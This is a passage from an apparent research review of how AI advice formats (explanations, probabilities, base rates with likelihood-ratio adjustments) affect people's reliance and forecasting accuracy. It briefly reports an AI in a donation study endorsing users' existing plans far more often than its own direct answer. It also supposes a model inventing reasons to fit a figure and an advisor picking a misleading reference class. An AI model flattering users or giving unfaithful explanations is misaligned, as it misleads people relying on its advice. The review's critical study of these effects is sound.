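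That gain doesn't mean the students became better at judging the advice, because explanations raised their trust in good and bad advice by nearly the same amount. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI would have to be for Bayes' rule to justify the students' changes of mind. Without explanations, students acted as if the AI were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%.

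Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had started with the right diagnosis. Before seeing the advice, they gave that diagnosis an average probability of 80%. The advice lowered this to 36% when it came without an explanation and to 21% when it came with one.

Much of the first drop may have been reasonable. Suppose a student assigns a probability of 80% to the right diagnosis and 10% to the wrong one the AI suggests. If the AI is right 73% of the time, spreads its errors evenly over the other four diagnoses and has evidence independent of the student's, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the right diagnosis to about 40%. The further drop is harder to justify. A list of the patient's symptoms presumably repeats what the student has just read in the case, so a student who treats it as new evidence counts the same facts twice.

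Khanna and colleagues compare this to anchoring, but the students may have believed that an AI that gives reasons is more reliable. A clearer test would use reasons that people know to be worthless, as the experiments with useless advice did with numbers. The altered marriage puzzle, in which an argument that no longer worked persuaded almost nobody, comes closest to such a test.

So a story can probably mislead people as badly as a number can, but it seems to mislead only those who can't see what is wrong with it. A number can sway even people who know that it means nothing. The puzzle-solvers could see the flaw, but medical students often can't when a wrong diagnosis is plausible.

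People's explanations may be a better guide to whether their advice is right than an AI's are. Khanna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which explanations between people helped true answers spread more than false ones, mainly because people gave richer explanations when they were right. Khanna and colleagues argue that an AI's explanations are about equally rich whether it is right or wrong, so the listener would lack that clue.

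### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by getting it right, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarized a passage and explained its summary. Working through the explanation was as hard as doing the reading task, which would explain why people accepted the AI's answer.

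Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the correct one of four exits from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The results mostly fit the account:

- Highlighting the route on the maze reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones.
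- Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation.
- When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed this. In the five tests where they did, people with AI help outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In the other 24, either there was no such gain or people might have achieved it without the explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves after the results were known, which makes the pattern less convincing.

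If people can check answers easily, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly without help, and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly. If the person can always recognize when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and classify the other 90% of images themselves, for a total accuracy of 10% + 80% × 90% = 82%.

The effort that checking takes explains much of the evidence in this section. Finding the price of the ball takes some insight, but anyone can check that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10. Someone who knows no physics would have to learn some before they could check an explanation about colliding carts. Sources helped the people who opened them, but those people spent about twice as long on each question, and most participants didn't open any.

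Theta's contradictions fit this account less well, since comparing 213 million with 430 million takes only seconds. People may not have known there was an error to find. They would have had to check every number in every explanation to catch the few that mattered, and they earned the same fee however they answered.

The account also doesn't explain why explanations would make over-reliance worse. If people skip an explanation because it is too hard to check, they should rely on the answer as much as they would without one, as they did with the written maze directions. But Theta's explanations made people accept more wrong answers, and the medical students moved further toward wrong diagnoses even though they earned more for accuracy. People seem to take an explanation's presence or length as a sign of quality. A paragraph of medical reasoning gives that impression, but a list of turns through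 a maze probably doesn't.

For a forecast, an AI advisor can at least make the individual facts easy to check. "The supplier confirmed the date in an email on 3 February", with a link to the email, is easier to check than "the supplier is reliable". The advisor should also give the case against its conclusion, since one-sided reasons can mislead even if they are all true. Fok and Weld suggest that to show which of three exits is nearest, an AI must draw the routes to all three, because one route alone gives people nothing to compare.

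### Convincing advice that changes nothing

People can find advice convincing without changing what they do, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. In their November 2026 study, 572 participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

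The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. People rated its advice as much more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

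One likely explanation is that the AI rarely pushed people to change their plans. It endorsed what the person already intended in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. It seems to have adapted to the user's view in conversation.

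People may therefore rate advice as convincing because it gives them good reasons for what they already wanted to do. By contrast, the AI gave the medical students a specific diagnosis that often conflicted with their own, and its explanations clearly changed their beliefs. The donation study doesn't show whether the AI's facts and reasons would have moved people if it had argued for giving the full £97.

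## What happened when numbers and reasons were tested side by side?

Few experiments have shown some people a probability and others reasons for an AI's answers to the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues did this with visual puzzles and with logic questions, and found that explanations were clearly the best format only for the logic questions.

### Visual puzzles

Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver had to work out the rules behind the grid and choose the missing panel from eight options. One hundred students, in five groups of 20, tried ten hard puzzles each. One group had no help, and the other four saw an AI's answer, which was right for six of the ten puzzles. Of those four groups, one saw only the answer, one also saw a written explanation, one also saw a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affected the AI's answer most, and one also saw the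 AI's probability for each option.

Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four were small enough to be due to chance, so there is no evidence that adding anything to the AI's answer improved students' scores. The best group, which saw probabilities, did about as well as someone who copied the AI every time would have.

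The groups did seem to differ in error recovery, or how often they replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one. It was 37.5% for students who saw probabilities and 16.2% for those who saw explanations. The differences in recovery across the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Because the AI was right 60% of the time, these figures determine overall accuracy:

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with right answers + 0.4 × error recovery

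Students agreed with right answers 75.8% of the time when they saw probabilities and 84.2% when they saw explanations. The formula gives an accuracy of 60.5% for probabilities and 57.0% for explanations, so probabilities led by less than 4 points in accuracy, compared with 21 points in recovery. If these rates stayed the same with a better AI, explanations would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

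The comparison is also flawed because the explanations and probabilities came from different systems. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a program trained on this type of puzzle. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that both systems were right 60% of the time. The students who saw explanations may have done worse at catching errors because Claude's errors were harder to catch.

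In a smaller experiment with 27 students, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Each student saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

Students would have done better with a simple rule than they did by weighing the AI's probabilities themselves. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the results would have been using the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% the same students achieved. The rule needs numbers, so it wouldn't work with written reasons.

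### Logic questions

In the other comparison, 80 students in four groups of 20 answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI answers, and again six of the ten were right.

| What students saw | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
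| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the AI's explanations scored above the AI's 60%. They beat the answer-only group by 24 points. By the same formula, 16 of those points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. These students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

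The explanations may have succeeded with the logic questions partly because readers can check a written argument against a written question, while a verbal description of shapes is hard to match to a picture. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. But the explanations also differed in what they covered. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option and showed students the unedited output. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude only for the logic behind its preferred answer. This difference may matter as much as the type of question, because comments on every option help people compare them.

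In the logic experiment, ChatGPT-5 wrote the probabilities in its reply. Nobody calibrated them, and they were often very high for wrong answers. The result therefore shows that good reasons can work better than poorly calibrated probabilities. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, calibrated confidence scores helped people much more than miscalibrated ones, which suggests that better probabilities would have narrowed the gap between the two.

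The paper also appears to misreport a statistic. It gives the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for differences in accuracy and in error recovery. Two different outcomes are unlikely to produce identical figures, so readers should check the latest version before relying on the recovery result. Separate tests comparing pairs of groups support the accuracy advantage.

Other recent experiments have not found that explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate, because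 reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

### Meals, loans and job applications

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a wider range of formats on 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes. Participants saw photographs of two meals and chose the one that would better keep blood sugar stable in a person with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they first chose alone. They could then revise their choice after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing one of six additions, such as the AI's confidence or a written explanation.

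The AI's bare choice persuaded people about equally well whether it was right or wrong. When it contradicted them, they switched 42% of the time if the AI was right and 46% if it was wrong, so there was plenty of room for a better format to help. Accuracy then rose significantly among the 18 people who saw confidence levels (p = 0.004) and the 18 who saw written explanations (p = 0.018), but not in the other four groups. (The paper mixes up its labels for written and visual explanations in places, but its abstract and discussion credit the written ones.)

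These results don't show which format was better, because Chen and colleagues tested the change in accuracy within each group but not the differences between groups. The confidence display also had a serious flaw. It showed the AI's confidence next to an estimate of the user's own chance of choosing correctly. A language model produced that estimate from the user's earlier choices, and its prompt included the right answer. People who saw a low estimate could have guessed that they were about to choose the wrong meal.

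Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalyzed the decisions of 242 people who judged loan or job applications while seeing an AI's verdict and its confidence. Some people also saw how each feature of the application, such as the applicant's income, had counted toward the verdict. Others also saw general rules that the AI followed.

When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds that the person was right by 2.8, and an explanation of the particular case multiplied them by 1.5. For someone with a 50% chance of being right, those effects would raise that chance to 74% and 59%, respectively. But the applications the AI was confident about were probably easier for people too. Since everyone saw the confidence level, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of an easy case, so it doesn't show that numbers matter more than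 reasons.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the best type of explanation seemed to depend on whether the reader enjoys effortful thinking. Explaining the particular case made people who dislike such thinking less likely to copy the AI's error, but made people who enjoy it more likely to. This finding is based on 133 decisions, and the percentages in the paper's text do not match its regression table, so the size of the effect is unclear.

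*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the AI's certainty and the explanation separately. Participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups. Confidence was slightly higher when the AI was more certain, so it seems to have depended on the AI's certainty and not on the explanations.

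### Reasons without a verdict

An advisor can also give reasons and leave the conclusion to the reader. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call this an "implicit answer" and compared it with two other ways of making people more careful. They had 400 people answer two LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice came in one of four formats:

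- an answer with a short explanation
- the same, with a reminder to verify the information
- the same, with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an implicit answer, which argued for an LSAT option without naming it, or explained how to estimate the beans but left out the final calculation

The table shows how often people followed advice that disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, following means moving more than halfway toward the AI's estimate.

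| Format | LSAT: advice would help | LSAT: advice would not help | Jars: advice would help | Jars: advice would not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With reminder | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, the implicit answer made people less likely to follow bad advice, but it may also have made them less likely to follow good advice. The simple reminder was the only format that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed, though Bo and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made. People might also learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer. None of the formats significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

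In the jar task, people given the implicit answer were equally likely to follow good and bad advice. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the answer. A likely explanation is that finishing the calculation took effort but didn't help them judge whether the advice was right. But people have to compare an LSAT argument with the options to find out which one it supports. Hiding the conclusion may help only when working it out also involves checking it.

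*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found a better way to withhold the AI's verdict. Participants judged whether a house's price would be low, medium or high, and divided 100 points among the three according to how likely each was. One group saw the AI's verdict and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the verdict. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a verdict.

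People who saw evidence on all three prices made more accurate judgments than the other two groups. Compared with people who saw the AI's verdict, they over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it slightly more. They also under-relied less than people who saw only the evidence for one hidden verdict. As with the LSAT explanations, covering every option seems to have helped.

This evidence was partly numerical, so the format's success doesn't show that words work better than numbers. For each feature, such as the age of the house, Le and colleagues calculated the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A positive value supports a price and a negative one counts against it, and adding the values is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

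### Forecasting with an AI assistant

People can't check a forecast in advance the way they can check a logic puzzle. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the largest of these experiments, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant as they worked.

One group used GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Its instructions were to start from similar past cases, adjust for current information, give arguments on both sides and state a range. A second group used the same model, but with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used a much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

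| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Told to reason well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Told to be noisy | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Errors are in standardized units, and lower is better. Both forecasting assistants beat the control, and the difference between them was not significant. This is surprising because the noisy assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When the researchers asked the assistants directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023, the careful assistant's figure was 20% too high and the noisy assistant's was 471% too high.

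A question asking for Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the computing power behind the currency, may have hidden the benefit of good advice, because some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the group with the careful assistant did significantly better than the group with the noisy one. But the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results, so this finding needs to be tested in a new study.

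The experiment can't show whether numbers or reasons helped, because both GPT-4 Turbo assistants could give both. The control assistant gave no forecasts, but it was also a weaker model, so the gain could have come from the forecasts, the reasoning or the better model. The experiment also had no group without AI. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have one model give different groups a number, reasons, both or neither.

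Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, describes a later pilot with questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. People working without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, where lower is better, and the four AI models averaged 0.055 on their own. Among 42 people who worked with one of the models, results depended on how they used it:

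- 24 people mostly adopted the AI's answer, and scored 0.104.
- 9 people used the AI to check a guess they had already made, and scored 0.317, which is worse than saying 50% every time.
- 9 people reasoned back and forth with the AI, and scored 0.038, close to the market's own 0.035.

Together these 42 people averaged about 0.136, hardly better than people without AI. Results differed strikingly within the group, but Ming sorted people by how they had worked, so the best users may just have been better forecasters. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers also had nearly twice its error, which is odd.

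Another 30 people used a small model that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt their own reasoning. A slightly larger share of them reasoned back and forth with the AI (30%, compared with 21%). But those who would probably have copied an answer lost the benefit of copying a better forecaster, and they did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. This was the weakest type of model in the pilot, and it asked questions instead of giving reasons, so a strong model that set out its evidence might do better.

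AI forecasters have improved since the 2023 experiment. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the platform's top human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026, though the systems were steadily improving. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes some researchers' claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, arguing that it relies on forecasts from July 2024 by superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. But most users aren't superforecasters, and even the weakest model in Ming's pilot beat the average person without AI. As the models improve, withholding their numbers will hurt ordinary users more.

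### Results by task

| Task | Can the person check the answer? | What does the person know that the AI doesn't? | Which format did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Yes, with effort | Nothing | No clear winner |
| LSAT questions, 80 students | Yes | Nothing | AI explanations, against poorly calibrated probabilities |
| LSAT questions, 400 people | Yes | Nothing | Answer and explanation with a reminder to verify |
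| Beans in a jar | Only roughly | Nothing | No clear winner, but the implicit answer did not help |
| House prices | Only roughly | Perhaps some general knowledge | Evidence on every option, without a verdict |
| Meals for diabetes | Partly | Perhaps some general knowledge | Confidence and written explanations both seemed to help |
| Loan and job applications | No | Perhaps some general knowledge | Unclear, because everyone saw confidence and an explanation |
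| Forecasts of quantities | Not in advance | News since April 2023, when the model's training data ended | Unclear, because both forecasting assistants could give numbers and reasons |
| Polymarket forecasts | Not in advance | Perhaps recent news | Unclear, though withholding answers hurt people who would have copied them |

In most of these tasks, the person knew little or nothing relevant that the AI didn't. Reasons should help most when the person does have such knowledge, like the factory buyer who knows that the supplier has just sold its stock. An experiment could test this by giving each participant a true, relevant fact that the AI lacks, then comparing advice given as a probability with advice given as reasons.

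## Does a base rate with adjustments give the benefits of both?

A base rate with adjustments gives the user both a probability and the reasons behind it. A user who knows something the AI doesn't can then correct the forecast instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

### The outside view and the inside view

The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense on how experts could make better forecasts. It separates information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot describe the case, and the usual sales of novels show how similar cases turned out. Forecasters now call reasoning from similar cases the *outside view* and reasoning from the particulars the *inside view*. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes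 overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view.

For example, a building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent problems that each have a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. People who think through a plan step by step tend to miss this, but the completion times of similar projects already reflect such problems.

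Kahneman and Tversky also argued that forecasts should stay closer to the average when outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose an editor finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of novels. The editor should forecast sales in the top 5% only if their impressions predict sales perfectly. If their impressions don't predict sales at all, the best guess is the average, and if they predict sales imperfectly, the forecast should fall between the two. Likelihood ratios have the same effect on probabilities, because weak evidence has a ratio close to 1 and barely moves the probability away from the base rate.

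Kahneman and Tversky noted that nobody had systematically tested their procedure, but versions of it are now common. In 2005, the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use one, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) instruct their AI forecasting agents to start with the outside view, so that "a vivid but unrepresentative story" doesn't dominate.

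### Correcting a forecast

Suppose the factory buyer asks whether a new order will arrive on time. The advisor finds that 80 of 100 similar orders did. There is a port strike, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for on-time arrival, and the supplier shipped half the goods early, which has a ratio of 1.5.

| Step | Odds of on-time delivery | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: 80 on time, 20 late | 80 / 20 = 4 | 80% |
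| Port strike | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 62% |
| Half the goods shipped early | 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 | 71% |

The buyer has just heard that the strike is over. Without the strike, the odds of an on-time delivery are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86%. If a reserve batch costs $2,000 this time and a late delivery still costs $10,000, the reserve is worth buying when the chance of an on-time delivery is below 80%. The buyer would have bought it at 71%, but doesn't need it at 86%.

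The buyer could not have made this correction from "71%" alone. With reasons but no numbers, the buyer would have known which factor to drop, but not what the chance was without it.

Odds also make the correction more accurate than percentage points do. In the table, the strike lowers the probability by 18 points and the early shipment raises it by 9. A buyer who added the 18 points back to 71% would get 89%, which is slightly too high because the number of points the same evidence adds or subtracts depends on the starting probability.

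Removing the strike adjustment completely may also be too simple. If the port has a backlog, the buyer might replace the 0.4 with 0.8, which gives odds of 4.8, or a probability of 83%. Some of the 100 past orders may also have run into strikes, in which case an order with no strike should do a little better than the base rate. The buyer can make either change because they can see the calculation.

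### When adjustments overlap

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the adjustments are independent given the outcome. Suppose the advisor also counts a queue of ships outside the port, with a ratio of 0.5, but the queue exists only because of the strike and adds no information. The odds fall from 2.4 to 1.2, and the chance from 71% to 55%. If a reserve batch costs $4,000 and the cut-off is 60%, this double counting leads the buyer to pay for one unnecessarily.

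Overlap between adjustments also makes the buyer's correction wrong. A buyer who removes the adjustment for the strike but leaves the one for the queue gets odds of 3, or 75%, instead of 86%. The advisor should combine the two into a single adjustment for disruption at the port. If it doesn't, the buyer may still spot the overlap in the list.

### Which past cases are similar?

The choice of reference class can decide the answer. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a forecaster could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. A broad class has more data but may include very different books, while a narrow one may have too few books to show the range of possible sales.

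The buyer's advisor has the same problem. Here are three classes it might use, with the same two adjustments.

| Reference class | On time | Chance after adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from comparable suppliers | 80 of 100 | 71% |
| Winter orders across the same border | 30 of 50 | 47% |
| This supplier's latest orders | 5 of 10 | 38% |

An advisor that wanted to sell the buyer a reserve batch could pick the last class without saying anything false. Ten orders are also weak evidence, since a supplier with a true on-time rate anywhere from about 20% to 80% could plausibly have such a record. Changing the class may also change the adjustments. If strikes are common at that border in winter, the 60% already partly reflects them.

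But a bare percentage may depend just as much on the advisor's choice of past cases, and the buyer can't see or challenge that choice. An advisor that shows its reference class can also show how much the choice matters. With a $2,000 reserve batch and an 80% cut-off, the buyer should buy the batch under all three classes while the strike continues. With a $4,000 batch and a 60% cut-off, the classes lead to different decisions, so the buyer should think harder about which past orders are most like this one.

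### Anchors, false precision and odds

A base rate may become an anchor. Kahneman and Tversky warned that planners who add a margin for delays usually stay too close to their original plan, and people who start from a base rate might make the same mistake. If the supplier's warehouse burns down, and the ratio for that event is 0.01, the chance of an on-time delivery should fall from 80% to 4%. Someone adjusting by feel might stop at 30%. An advisor who multiplies the odds avoids this mistake, but a reader might still remember "80 of 100" and give too little weight to the adjustments.

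The ratios can also look more precise than they are. The advisor may have good records of past deliveries but only a rough idea of how a strike affects them. It could then give ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.6 for the strike and 1.2 to 2 for the early shipment. Combining the two low values and then the two high ones gives a chance between 59% and 83%. That range includes the 80% cut-off for a $2,000 reserve batch, so it may be worth calling the port before deciding. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, goes further, arguing that we should allow indeterminate probability judgments, where no single figure is right. The buyer still has to choose, so a best estimate is useful alongside the range.

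Many readers don't think in odds, so *natural frequencies* (counts of cases, such as "80 of 100 orders") may be easier to follow. The table shows 1,000 imagined orders that fit the ratios in the example.

| Orders | On time | Late | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| With a port strike | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| With a strike and half the goods shipped early | 60 | 25 | 71% |
| With half the goods shipped early, strike or not | 600 | 100 | 86% |

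The buyer who knows the strike is over can use the last row without multiplying anything. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people often reason more accurately about probabilities when they see frequencies. But few companies have records of 85 orders that combined a strike with an early shipment. An advisor that calculates such counts from estimated ratios should say so, or the table will give a false impression of precision too.

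### Do base rates make people's forecasts better?

Forecasters who use base rates tend to be more accurate. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied the written reasons, or *rationales*, that people gave in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster took the inside view and wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

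The researchers trained a program to recognize rationales that compare the question with similar cases, using words such as "last", "past" and "average". Forecasters' average scores for such comparisons had a correlation with their accuracy of 0.18 among 485 paid online workers and 0.32 in data from four years of an earlier tournament. A correlation of 0.32 means the scores account for about 10% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Longer rationales scored higher on comparisons, but length alone predicted accuracy less well.

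These correlations don't show that using base rates caused the better forecasts, since skilled forecasters may do many things well. The earlier tournament provides stronger evidence because it assigned people to training at random. The training taught people to find comparison classes and improved their accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations. But it also covered other skills, such as averaging several predictions and avoiding overconfidence. After allowing for length, the training raised the comparison score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from base rates.

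Karvetski and colleagues also concede that the outside view isn't always more accurate. A shrewd insight into an unusual leader can give a better forecast than a crude comparison with leaders who have little in common. But they claim the outside view is likely to be more accurate over many questions.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, found similar results, though from much of the same tournament data. The researchers used a language model to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 rationales. It found causal reasoning in 77% of them but statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates, in only 19%. When the researchers combined the patterns to predict each forecaster's accuracy, reliance on the inside view had one of the largest negative weights. Statistical reasoning had almost no weight,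 perhaps because other patterns already captured the same information.

### Do base rates make language models' forecasts better?

Telling a model to use base rates seems to help a little at most. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using the same 100 forecasting questions. The table compares three of these prompts with a plain request for a probability. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. Lower scores are better, so a negative change means better forecasts.

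| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency and adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The two base-rate prompts met this standard only in the simpler analysis, which didn't account for differences in question difficulty or model ability. In a second study, which added two reasoning models, the researchers combined base-rate prompts with each other and with instructions to think step by step. No combination produced a significant improvement after correction.

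The harm from the Bayesian prompt matters more here because the worked example uses Bayes' rule. In the second study, a prompt for odds also made forecasts worse, by 0.023. The model had to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final figure.

The problem was probably the numbers the models used, not the arithmetic. The prompts supplied no records of past cases, so the models had to recall or guess those numbers. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. The models may have treated guessed ratios as stronger evidence than they were. Current models are much better and can often look up records, so they may not have this problem. The result is still a good reason to test the format before adopting it.

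Models can also misjudge the particulars of a case. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding news articles improved models' forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumors and recent events. A base rate might limit such errors, but not if the model gives the rumor a large likelihood ratio.

A developer could avoid the risk to accuracy by letting the model forecast in whatever way works best and then present the result as a base rate with adjustments. But the model might then invent adjustments to fit its figure. A buyer who removed the adjustment for the strike would calculate 86%, even if the model would have forecast 75% without the strike. The correction works only if the reasons are faithful, meaning that the forecast depends on them.

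### Does the format help the reader?

The evidence so far is about whether base rates improve an advisor's forecasts. It doesn't show whether they help people use those forecasts, because either benefit can occur without the other.

The evidence about readers is indirect. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, the most helpful display listed numerical evidence much like the adjustments in the delivery example. But that display included no verdict, and the experiment didn't test a base rate followed by adjustments to a final probability.

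The 2026 study by Karvetski and colleagues also looked at how well readers judge forecasters' reasons. During the tournament, other forecasters had rated rationales without seeing the accompanying probabilities. These raters had already forecast the same questions, and they used a rating scale meant to reward the principles taught in training, including the use of comparison classes. Even so, the average ratings of 5,190 rationales had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. A single score combining the language model's patterns had a correlation of 0.23.

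Neither figure could be very high, because chance plays a large part in whether a single forecast turns out well. But the raters also gave heavy weight to length, which was almost unrelated to accuracy, and hardly penalized extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast. In a second dataset, where people rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecast, the correlation rose to 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the language model's score.

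These results suggest that a long list of adjustments could impress readers regardless of its quality. They don't show how readers would use a base rate and adjustments that led to a stated probability. The tournament's raters could revise their own forecasts after reading a rationale, but the study analyzed only their ratings. Comparing how raters revised their forecasts after reading rationales with and without a base rate would show more directly whether base rates help readers.

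## Can the probabilities that language models state be trusted?

If even experienced forecasters struggle to judge the reasons behind a forecast, users depend heavily on the number being right. Most of the evidence on the probabilities that language models state concerns answer confidence, the chance that an answer is correct, because researchers can check an answer at once but may have to wait months to see whether an event happens.

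### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Suppose the buyer gives a model a contract and asks for the delivery date, and the model answers "1 March". Researchers could estimate the model's confidence from its token probabilities, from how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or by asking it how confident it is.

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that these probabilities apply to wordings, not claims. For example, the model might give 40% to "1 March", 35% to "March 1" and 15% to "the first of March". The date then has a total probability of 90%, but the wording "1 March" has only 40%. Token probabilities can also be high for a false sentence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their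 Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits the ones around it.

Asking a model the question ten times and counting how often it gives the same date avoids the problem of wording. But the model can make the same mistake every time. If an amendment on the last page changes the date and the model overlooks it, all ten answers may give the same wrong date.

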